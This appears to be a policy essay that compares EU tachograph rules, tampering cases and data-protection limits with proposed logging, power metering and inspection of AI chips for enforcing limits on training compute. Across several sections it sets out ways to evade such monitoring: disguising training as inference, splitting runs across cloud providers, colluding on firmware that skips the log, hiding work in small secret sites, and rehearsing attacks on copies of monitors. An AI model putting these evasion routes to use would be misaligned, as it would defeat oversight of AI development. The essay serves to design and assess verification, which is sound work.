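In 2014, the European Union let authorities use drivers' personal data to check compliance with only two laws, the tachograph regulation and the driving-time rules. An amendment in force since August 2020 added nine more, covering operators' licences, haulage abroad, coach services, working time, speed limiters, combined transport (journeys partly by road and partly by rail or water) and the posting of workers. The amended article makes no exception for data that tachographs had already recorded.

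| Rule | 2014 law | After the 2020 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Laws that authorities may check with drivers' personal data | 2 | 11 |
| Kinds of occasion on which the tachograph stores a position | 3 | 5 |
| Kinds of data in a radio reading | 11 | 12 |
| Time limit for deleting a radio reading | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Automatic fines from a radio reading | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Connection for outside devices | Optional | Compulsory in version 2 |
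| Driver's consent before an outside device uses personal data | Required | Required |

The written rules on how officers handle the data are still in place, but there seem to be no public figures on whether officers delete radio readings on time. The limits on what the tachograph records and what the data may be used for have loosened.

The radio data has grown by more than the table shows. The amendment added one item to the list, "exceeding maximum driving time", but version 2 tachographs transmit the driving times themselves, so officers receive the hours even of drivers who have broken no rule. In 2016, the European Commission also required the same radio equipment to be able to carry other data, such as the truck's weight.

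The best case for the extra data is that some rules are hard to enforce without it. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/1057* (2020), a driver who crosses a country without loading or unloading there does not count as posted to it. If a Polish driver takes a load to France through Germany, German employment terms do not apply. If the driver also picks up a load in Cologne and delivers it in Stuttgart, those terms apply to that job. The border crossings look the same in both cases, and only the loading and unloading records distinguish them. These records can help a driver claim the right pay and protect honest hauliers from rivals who underpay.

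Cost was another reason. In the preamble to the amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the legislators argued that the authorities should make full use of the tachograph to enforce the rules more cheaply. Automatic border records also save drivers some work, since without a smart tachograph they have to stop at or after each border and enter the crossing by hand.

The case against is that the EU changed the terms after drivers and operators had accepted the device. Under the draft that the Supervisor examined in 2011, the tachograph would have recorded only where each working day started and ended. It now also records border crossings and deliveries, which reveal much more about a driver's movements and a haulier's customers. Using the log for new purposes also creates new reasons to cheat. For example, a haulier that obeys the driving-time rules but does illegal cabotage now has a motive to falsify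 positions or omit a loading entry.

The amendment also brought forward the deadline for refitting older trucks that work abroad, from 2034 to 2024 or 2025, depending on the device they had. Hungary challenged this at the European Court of Justice, which ruled on 15 joined cases in *Lithuania v Parliament and Council* (2024). Hungary argued that nobody had properly assessed the cost, which it put at about €2,000 per vehicle for 60% of the Hungarian fleet. The court found that two studies from 2018 had given the legislators enough information. None of Hungary's three arguments against the new deadline concerned privacy, so this part of the judgment does not settle whether the extra data is justified.

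Parliament and the Council had to vote on these changes, because the Commission cannot use its technical rules to make the tachograph record new kinds of data. Even so, a company that accepts a log on its AI chips because the law limits how the log can be used should expect a later legislature to reconsider that limit. Automatic deletion is a stronger protection, since no later law can recover deleted data. But if the state can order owners to replace the device, deletion protects only past data.

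### The speed limiter in the same cab

A speed limiter enforces a rule without reporting anything about the driver. The European Union made limiters compulsory in 1992, explaining that the powerful engines trucks need to climb hills also let them go too fast on level roads for their brakes and tyres. The first rules covered goods vehicles over 12 tonnes and buses over 10 tonnes. A 2002 directive extended them to smaller buses and goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes, according to Transport & Mobility Leuven's *Evaluation study on Speed Limitation Devices* (2013).

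A built-in limit suits speed because the device can measure speed directly and the maximum is always the same. It doesn't suit driving time, because a truck that shut down after nine hours might stop on a motorway, and the driver might have been entitled to a tenth hour that day.

CE Delft's *Ex-post evaluation on the installation and use of speed limitation devices* (2021) estimated that limiters had cut fatal motorway accidents involving heavy vehicles by 9% and saved about 50 lives a year. These figures come from a model of how speed affects accidents. The accident statistics showed no clear effect, mainly because the data was poor, so the figures are only a rough guide.

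The evidence on tampering is contradictory. The people CE Delft interviewed did not see fraud as a problem, and the evaluation mentions fraud only as a problem in literature from outside the EU. But an early paper by Transport & Mobility Leuven for the same evaluation cites a 2008 Canadian government review that found a "high incidence of tampering". The review covered Australia and two countries that were then EU members, Britain and Sweden.

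Officials may also have missed tampering because they did not test for it. In 1997, the British annual inspection included only a visual check of the limiter, as Hook reported in the magazine Commercial Motor.

A speed limiter does not record its own failure, but the tachograph's record of speed over the last 24 hours of movement may reveal it. A short burst above 90 kilometres an hour is weak evidence of a fault, because a limiter only restricts the engine and a loaded truck can gain speed downhill. Twenty minutes at 105 on a level motorway would be hard to explain if the limiter were working. The 2014 law said tachographs should help to check speed limiters, but its data-protection article did not allow personal data to be used for this. The 2020 amendment removed the contradiction.

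The tachograph is no help if the same trick defeats both it and the speed limiter. In January 2009, British officers stopped a truck on the A30 near Truro after someone saw it travelling at 80 miles an hour (129 kilometres an hour), although its limiter should have held it to 56 miles an hour. Examiners found that the driver had used a magnet to interfere with both devices. Truro magistrates sentenced the driver to 16 weeks in prison and a 15-month driving ban, according to Commercial Motor's *Tampering with evidence* (2010).

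The case was discovered because someone saw how fast the truck was going. An officer who had looked only at the tachograph's speed record would probably have seen nothing wrong.

Commercial Motor reports that police in the English Midlands found magnets in 30% of the foreign trucks they targeted in early 2010. Because the police chose which trucks to check, the figure is weak evidence of how common magnets were in foreign trucks generally. It also doesn't show how many of the magnets disabled a limiter.

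The lesson for AI chips is to measure computation in two independent ways. If a chip's computation cap and its log both relied on the same counter, anyone who slowed the counter would defeat both.

### Sending a few flags instead of the log

Remote early detection falls between leaving the log in the truck and reporting it, because the truck sends only a few fields to the officer's reader. A single reading reveals little about the driver, but a fixed reader on a motorway could collect enough readings to build a history of every truck that passes, including its driving times. The three-hour deletion rule prevents this if officers follow it.

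A well-made manipulation device may trigger no flags, but authorities can still check the truck at random or because of its operator's risk rating.

An AI chip could work in a similar way. When an authority asked, it could send signed answers to four questions:

- Has the chip run any unapproved firmware?
- Has anyone opened its case?
- Is its total computation below an agreed figure?
- How many entries does its log contain?

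The authority would learn nothing about the model or its training data from the answers. It could use them to choose chips for inspection, but would need to keep inspecting others at random in case the answers were false.

### What a chip's log could reveal

Someone other than a device's owner may have the most to lose from its log. A haulier owns the tachograph, but it records the driver's activity. Similarly, a cloud company owns its chips, but a log of the work run on them could show which customers rented large numbers of chips and when. If a small drug company suddenly rented 5,000, a competitor who saw the log might guess that it had found something promising.

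Logs that help an inspector identify a training run can reveal much more. Anyone who stole the training transcript could run the model without paying to train it, whereas a single weight snapshot from the run would be of little use to a thief. The transcript also reveals the developer's settings, and its training data may include medical records, private messages or text under a confidential licence.

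### What hashes can hide

Hashes solve much of this problem, because the owner keeps the readable data until an inspection. But a hash doesn't protect information that is easy to guess. If a log contained hashes of customers' names, a rival could hash the names of 5,000 likely companies and look for matches. To prevent this, the chip could add a secret random number to each name before hashing it, and the owner could reveal the number only to an inspector.

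The number of hashes can also reveal how many chips are working. Suppose chips send their hashes to the authority and each working chip produces one every ten days on average. An authority that receives 1,000 a day can infer that about 10,000 chips are working. Idle chips could hide this by sending meaningless hashes at the same rate, as long as an inspector could later tell which ones were meaningless.

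During an inspection, an isolated computer like the one in Cankaya's design can keep the data itself secret. But both sides have to agree on the questions beforehand, because each yes-or-no answer reveals a little more about the data. If the inspector could ask whether a run was above a new threshold each time, ten questions would narrow its size down to one of 1,024 ranges.

Reporting hashes early also makes a later inspection more reliable. If the authority receives a hash in June, an inspector can check in December that the owner has not altered June's data, even though the authority has never seen that data. The tachograph system has no equivalent, so if a record disappears from the vehicle unit, the driver card and the company's files, the state has no hash to show that it existed.

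### What an authority misses without routine reports

The first loss is early warning. In the earlier example, a company trained a model on 10,000 chips and passed the legal limit of 10^25 FLOP on day 12. If the chips reported their computation every week, the authority could notice on day 14. With inspections every 30 days, counted from the start of the run, it would find out on day 30 at the earliest, when the run would have reached about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

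Weekly reports can also come too late. At full speed, 100,000 chips could reach the limit in about 28 hours and finish the run before the next report. To stop a run that fast, the authority would need almost continuous reports or a limit built into the chips.

An authority without reports also cannot add up all the owners' activity. EU inspectors check fewer than 5% of drivers' working days, so most tachograph records are never counted in any official total. For AI chips, a total could help a government see how quickly training was growing or notice that ten companies had all become unusually busy at once, but it would not prove that they were training the same model. To prove that, the authority would need something like the signed receipts that Petrie and colleagues propose, which connect computation to a particular result.

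Finally, the authority may not notice when a log stops. In the worked example from the previous section, inspectors check about 770 chips a year out of 100,000, so they would reach a given chip about once every 130 years on average. If one chip stopped logging or disappeared, they would probably never find out. They would be much more likely to notice if many chips disappeared together. If 3,819 were missing, a round of 63 random checks would have about a 91% chance of including at least one of them.

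If chips reported weekly, the authority would notice within days if even one stopped. Each report would only need to be a signed message confirming that the chip was still running approved firmware and still keeping its log. It wouldn't have to include what the chip had been computing. Someone would have to follow up missed reports, since some would be caused by network faults or repairs. Data centres with no outside connection would need another method.

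### Weighing the arrangements

The table compares the three arrangements and two intermediate forms. It assumes that the devices work and that nobody has falsified the data.

| Arrangement | What leaves the owner | When the authority learns of a breach | What an inspector can check later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in limit | Nothing | Usually never, because the device prevents it | Whether the limit is still intact |
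| Log read on demand | Nothing until an inspection | At an inspection | The full log, if it still exists |
| Log with flags | A few warnings and totals | Possibly at the next query | The full log, if it still exists |
| Log with reported hashes | Hashes, and perhaps signs of how many chips are active | At an inspection | The full log, and whether it has changed since the report |
| Routine reporting of usage | Usage data | At the next report | The reports, and any log the owner has kept |

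The main advantage of a log read on demand is that an authority cannot leak or misuse data it has never received. A central database of usage reports would be an obvious target for spies, and one break-in could expose every company in it. If the logs stayed in the devices, spies would have to steal them from each owner separately.

This argument's weakness is that the log still exists, and a government can later change who may read it and why. In about six years, the EU added nine laws to the list that tachograph records can be used to enforce. An AI company could reasonably worry that a log meant for checking training limits would later be used for copyright claims or tax audits. The best defence is to record as little as possible and delete the records once they have served their purpose, but that leaves inspectors with less evidence.

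Routine reporting could cover every registered chip every week, while the inspections in the worked example reach less than 1% of the fleet in a year. Routine reporting would also make missing chips much easier to spot.

However, a chip that keeps a false log can also send false reports, so routine reporting would still need inspections. Routine reporting is also hardest to agree on between rival states, because they would have to tell each other about their AI projects while the work was under way. For them, reporting only hashes seems the better compromise, because it makes the record hard to rewrite and reveals much less.

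A built-in limit can prevent the harm, which a log cannot do. This matters more for AI than for trucks. A driver's violation ends when the driver stops driving, but a model trained in breach of the rules still exists afterward, and punishing its owner does not remove any copies already made.

A chip with a built-in cap on computation can enforce only rules whose compliance it can measure, and a count of its own computation doesn't show what the work is for or how much other chips have contributed. A cap low enough to stop an owner from spreading a forbidden run over more chips would also stop lawful work. If somebody disabled the cap, the chip would keep running, much as a truck with a broken speed limiter can go faster. An inspector would therefore still need a log, with a separate source of measurements, to find out whether the cap had worked.

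## Which tachograph failures would recur on chips, and where does the comparison fail?

Each of the tachograph's main weak points has a counterpart on AI chips. The table lists the closest one and rates the inspector's task against the same task in trucking.

| Weak point in trucking | Counterpart on AI chips | Task for a chip inspector |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor measures false motion | Firmware truthfully logs misleading work | Easier to notice, harder to interpret |
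| A driver uses someone else's card | Several owners or cloud customers share a training run | Easier with weight snapshots, no easier with billing records |
| A workshop approves a false set-up | A chipmaker signs firmware that can skip the log, or a technician tampers with a machine | Harder, especially between rival states |
| Old devices stay on the road | Chips without a log stay in use | Harder |
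| Inspectors lack tools and training | No chip inspectorate exists yet | Fewer people needed, but with rarer skills |

### A sensor that measures the wrong thing

A magnet near the gearbox makes an intact tachograph record a false rest. A chip owner could do something similar without altering the firmware, by disguising a training run as everyday use of a finished model. The firmware would log the chip's operations accurately, but the log would mislead inspectors.

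A weight snapshot is harder to fake than a gearbox pulse because it has to fit a plausible training history, while all pulses look alike. However, the firmware saves a snapshot only if it detects training.

The EU responded to false motion signals by adding a second source of data. Power use could play the same role for chips, because every calculation uses electricity. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current that a GPU, the most common type of AI chip, drew during 23.4 hours of idling, training and everyday use of models. Software that had learned only from permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the periods that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When hidden training alternated with declared work, the software caught all 188 episodes, half of them within three seconds.

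It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if 10,000 chips each raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 27,000 a day. They would have to concentrate on chips with repeated alarms. The test treated all training as forbidden. If a law allowed training up to a certain size, inspectors would still need to find out how large a run was.

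The method depends on an honest initial recording of permitted work, much as a tachograph depends on honest calibration. Kimpson warns that if the owner secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can miss later training and still appear to work normally during declared work.

Inspectors could also meter the whole data centre's power use. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study had measured how often power readings would wrongly suggest training. Six months later, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) supplied figures from simulated data. When the owner did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of eight ways of hiding a run defeated it, and a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of runs hidden that way.

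In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with that disguise also took 93 to 267% more computation. The longer run would leave roughly two to four times as many weight snapshots, so an owner who fooled the meter would make the chips' logs more revealing.

If they can meter the building, chip inspectors may therefore find it easier than truck inspectors do to notice undeclared activity. Identifying the activity is harder, because training, everyday use and climate modelling are all arithmetic, whereas a truck is either moving or not.

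### Work under another name

A driver with a borrowed card can split a 15-hour day into two legal ones. A developer could similarly split computation between cloud companies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total computation twice a year to the US agency that enforces export controls, or to approved auditors. They would calculate this by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed the customer used and the number of seconds.

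A developer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and runs each at 40% of its top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second uses about 10^24 FLOP. If the developer rents the same amount from each of ten companies, the total is about 10^25 FLOP, but each company sees only a tenth of it. The proposal therefore says that cloud companies would probably need to share their data.

The EU's linked registers of driver cards cannot detect a driver using a friend's genuine card, and shared billing data would likewise miss an account in another firm's name. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares the problem to money laundering, in which criminals split payments to stay below reporting limits. Banks respond by checking who really owns and controls a customer, and cloud companies could do the same.

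Weight snapshots would be much better evidence than bills. Six hours of driving look the same whoever is at the wheel, but chips that share a training run hold parts of the same model. A true transcript for one customer's snapshot would therefore also cover the work of the other customers in that run.

A developer could also spread a training run over many small sites at extra cost, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). Rahman recommends chip tracking as one of several countermeasures.

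When inspectors find a shared run, they have to decide whether to blame the cloud company or its customer. Baker and colleagues suggest a duty to report violations. A cloud company that failed to report one it should have noticed could then share the blame. EU law is stricter with hauliers, who are generally liable for their drivers' tachograph offences.

### Who signs the firmware?

A workshop card lets a dishonest mechanic enter false values with genuine tools. For a chip, the closest equivalent is the key that the chipmaker uses to sign firmware. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* acknowledges that a chipmaker and an owner could collude on firmware with a hidden way to disable the log. One dishonest firmware release could affect every chip that installs it, whereas a corrupt workshop can falsify records only for the trucks it services. The American cases in which suppliers of electronic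 logging devices erased driving time are therefore a closer precedent than any European workshop.

On the other hand, regulators would have far fewer chipmakers to watch than tachograph workshops. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting authority could take over firmware approval from the chipmaker. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told them that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design. Shavit recommends publishing the design of the part that checks the firmware, so that outsiders can look for hidden weaknesses. When he wrote, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AMD had agreed to adopt one such design, Caliptra.

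Even all of this may not be enough between rival states. Inspectors across the EU can trust a tachograph's signature because every member state accepts the same root authority. The United States and China share no such authority, and Cankaya doubts that either would trust the other's chip companies to resist pressure from their own government.

One way around this is to keep the record outside the chip, as Cankaya's network taps would. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the same idea to a data centre's connection to the outside world. Dishonest firmware could not alter the record, but inspectors would have to make sure no other connection left the building.

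Repairs would need supervision too. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of who enters a data centre and which devices they touch, whereas the authorities check tachograph workshops only from time to time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that chips should be designed to reveal tampering rather than to rule it out, because physical attacks on secure hardware will remain possible. Tachograph seals serve the same purpose.

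### Old chips without a log

Four years after digital tachographs became compulsory in new vehicles, three-quarters of the fleet still used paper discs. But those vehicles had number plates, and an officer who stopped one could see which kind of tachograph it had.

Old chips are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming a company, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. It matched only about three million chips, or 15% of the total, to specific data centres, but it searched only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more.

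Chips without a log will make up a shrinking share of the world's computing capacity. If that capacity keeps growing 2.6 to 3.3 times a year, the chips in use today will provide only 3 to 6% of it in three years. But they will still be about as fast as they are now, and better training methods will let their owners build more capable models with them. Owners can also pool old chips for a single training run, whereas a driver with an old tachograph can hide the hours of only one truck.

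A register would be the first step. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers registers of chips and data centres feasible in less than a year. It suggests including any data centre that uses more than one megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s, even if it has no AI chips yet. There may be thousands or tens of thousands of such sites, which is manageable given that EU inspectors visited 84,128 transport companies in 2021 and 2022.

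Governments could require owners to fit external sensors or network taps to older chips, as the EU required international hauliers to replace older tachographs. They could do this only for chips they had found.

### Inspectors without tools or training

In 2021–2022, EU countries had about one unit of equipment for analysing tachograph records for every two officers trained to do so. A chip inspectorate could be much smaller, because a few hundred people could do the sampling. But its staff would have to examine hardware for tampering and check training transcripts on computers that both sides trusted, and hardly anyone has done this. Shavit suggests that companies, governments and non-profits should start practising inspections now, which would also give a better idea of what inspections cost.

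Chip inspectors could surprise a cheat more easily than an officer with a standard tachograph reader can. The owner has to commit to a training transcript before learning how inspectors will test it, so inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. If the law made owners keep records for years, inspectors could also re-examine old runs with newer tests.

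Cankaya points out that an attacker can practise on a copy of the monitoring equipment and then use only the methods that work reliably. Someone who sells manipulation devices can do the same with a second-hand tachograph.

Inspectors also need a way to handle doubtful results. An officer who suspects a tachograph can send the truck to a workshop, but shutting down a data centre costs far more. Cankaya warns that an agreement between states would soon collapse if one side treated every technical fault as cheating. But cheating would become safer if owners could blame every anomaly on a malfunction. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe steps: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary halt to the chips concerned and partial penalties.

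### Private buildings

Spanish officers caught the driver with the magnet because they had seen the truck moving while its tachograph recorded rest. Chips are kept in private buildings, where no passer-by can see whether a chip is running while its log records it as idle.

A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a lot of power and cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect sites above ten megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Even a clear satellite image only proves that the building exists. To find out what the chips are doing, inspectors need instruments inside the building or help from someone who works there.

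Small sites matter even if they cannot handle a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a developer could do forbidden research in a small secret data centre and then apply the results in a large run on monitored chips. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the monitored run, but not if the developer also trained the model in secret.

Employees could partly replace the witness at the roadside. A driver can cheat alone, but many people work on a large AI model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Any of them could report a violation, much as a Dutch union exposed the use of magnets in 2008. But a developer might tell only a few trusted people that a run was illegal, and teams may shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

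### Richer and more powerful cheats

Most hauliers are small firms that would have to buy a manipulation device. A large AI company has its own engineers, and a state can also use its intelligence services.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sets different goals for different opponents. Against companies and well-funded groups outside government, a security feature only has to make cheating more expensive than obeying the rules. A state may be willing to spend almost any amount, so the goal is to ensure its attack leaves evidence an inspector can find.

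The role of government is a bigger difference. EU countries inspect hauliers and are not supposed to side with them, although some inspect badly (six missed the minimum number of checks in 2021–2022). Under an international agreement on AI, a government might help its own companies hide a run. Cankaya designs for the worst case, in which a government and all its companies work together. Unlike a haulier, a state could also withdraw from the rules. Shavit acknowledges that his system works only as long as the monitored party consents.

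In the earlier estimate, the expected fine for using a well-made device to cheat a tachograph was only about €520 a year. A rich AI company could face a much larger penalty and, if the sampling works, a 90% chance of detection. It might still risk the fine to gain a lead over its rivals.

Punishing a state is harder. The options Baker and colleagues list include sanctions, export controls and even military attack, all of which would also harm the country that used them.

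### A model outlasts the offence

Detecting a violation late can still prevent a tired driver's next offence, but it does not remove copies of a developer's model. Shavit notes that people could make such copies without leaving a trace and run them on consumer hardware, which his system would not monitor.

His answer is to find the run before it reaches the legal limit. Inspectors would continuously select chips to check, looking for runs that had used only a fraction of the permitted computation. They could then ask the owner how large the run was expected to become and keep checking it. A very fast run might still finish before they caught it.

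Late detection would still have some value. Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to prevent access to a given AI ability forever, because chips and training methods keep improving. They see verification mainly as a way to understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. For that purpose, discovering a dangerous model a month after training is much better than discovering it when someone uses it.

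### Few runs and few suppliers

Tachographs are fitted to millions of vehicles, and most individual offences do little or no harm, so inspectors who stopped nine out of ten offenders would prevent most of the danger. But a 90% chance of detecting a single forbidden training run still leaves a 10% chance that the system fails completely, and the harm from that failure depends on the model being trained.

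The small number of large runs also helps inspectors, since each leaves evidence on thousands of chips. The supply chain relies on few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that only three firms make the fast memory AI chips need, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Nobody can currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips, so governments could track new chips from the start.

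They expect that, as violations require less computation, the search for existing hidden chips will fail first. But the eight proposals they reviewed concentrate more on monitoring known data centres.

Logs could take until sometime in the 2030s to become widespread, and the advantage of a narrow supply chain may not last that long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that control over chip manufacturing will weaken at some point between about 2032 and 2036, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and developers get better at training models across separate sites.

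### Why the precedent is encouraging

The tachograph is useful despite its faults, which is the best argument for optimism about chip logs. Millions of privately owned devices keep records that can be used against their owners, and inspectors catch many offenders just by reading those records. Cheats found ways around each generation of the device, but the EU kept the basic system and repeatedly added evidence from independent sources.

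Chip regulators could use several kinds of evidence from the beginning. An owner hiding a run might have to falsify the log, the power meter readings and the network tap data, and also keep every employee quiet. A single mistake could expose the whole run, whereas a haulier caught with one cheating device may still be using others.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with a serious effort, states could probably verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years. One scheme would need special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked, where they could analyse confidential data. Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Shavit cites the START treaties, under which Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

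### Why it is a warning

The case against relying on the precedent is that the tachograph had unusually favourable conditions. The EU had legal authority over its hauliers, a common technical standard, outside certification and police on the roads. Yet after four decades, there is no reliable estimate of how many records are false.

The EU was also slow to fix known problems. It required a second source of motion data only in vehicles registered from 2012, more than three years after the Dutch magnet scandal. It could learn from cheating after the fact because there were many cases and each did limited harm. Chip inspectors would have few cases to learn from, and the first cheating method they missed might hide the most dangerous run.

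This warning is strongest for agreements between rival states, because those states may help their own companies cheat. A government that regulates large companies in known data centres is much closer to the EU's position, because it can compel them to accept inspections and punish them if they refuse.

Both kinds of regulator would need practice before relying on the logs. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects and red teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. But this helps only if someone acts on the findings. Anderson warned about mixed fleets of digital and analogue trucks, and the changeover was still slow.
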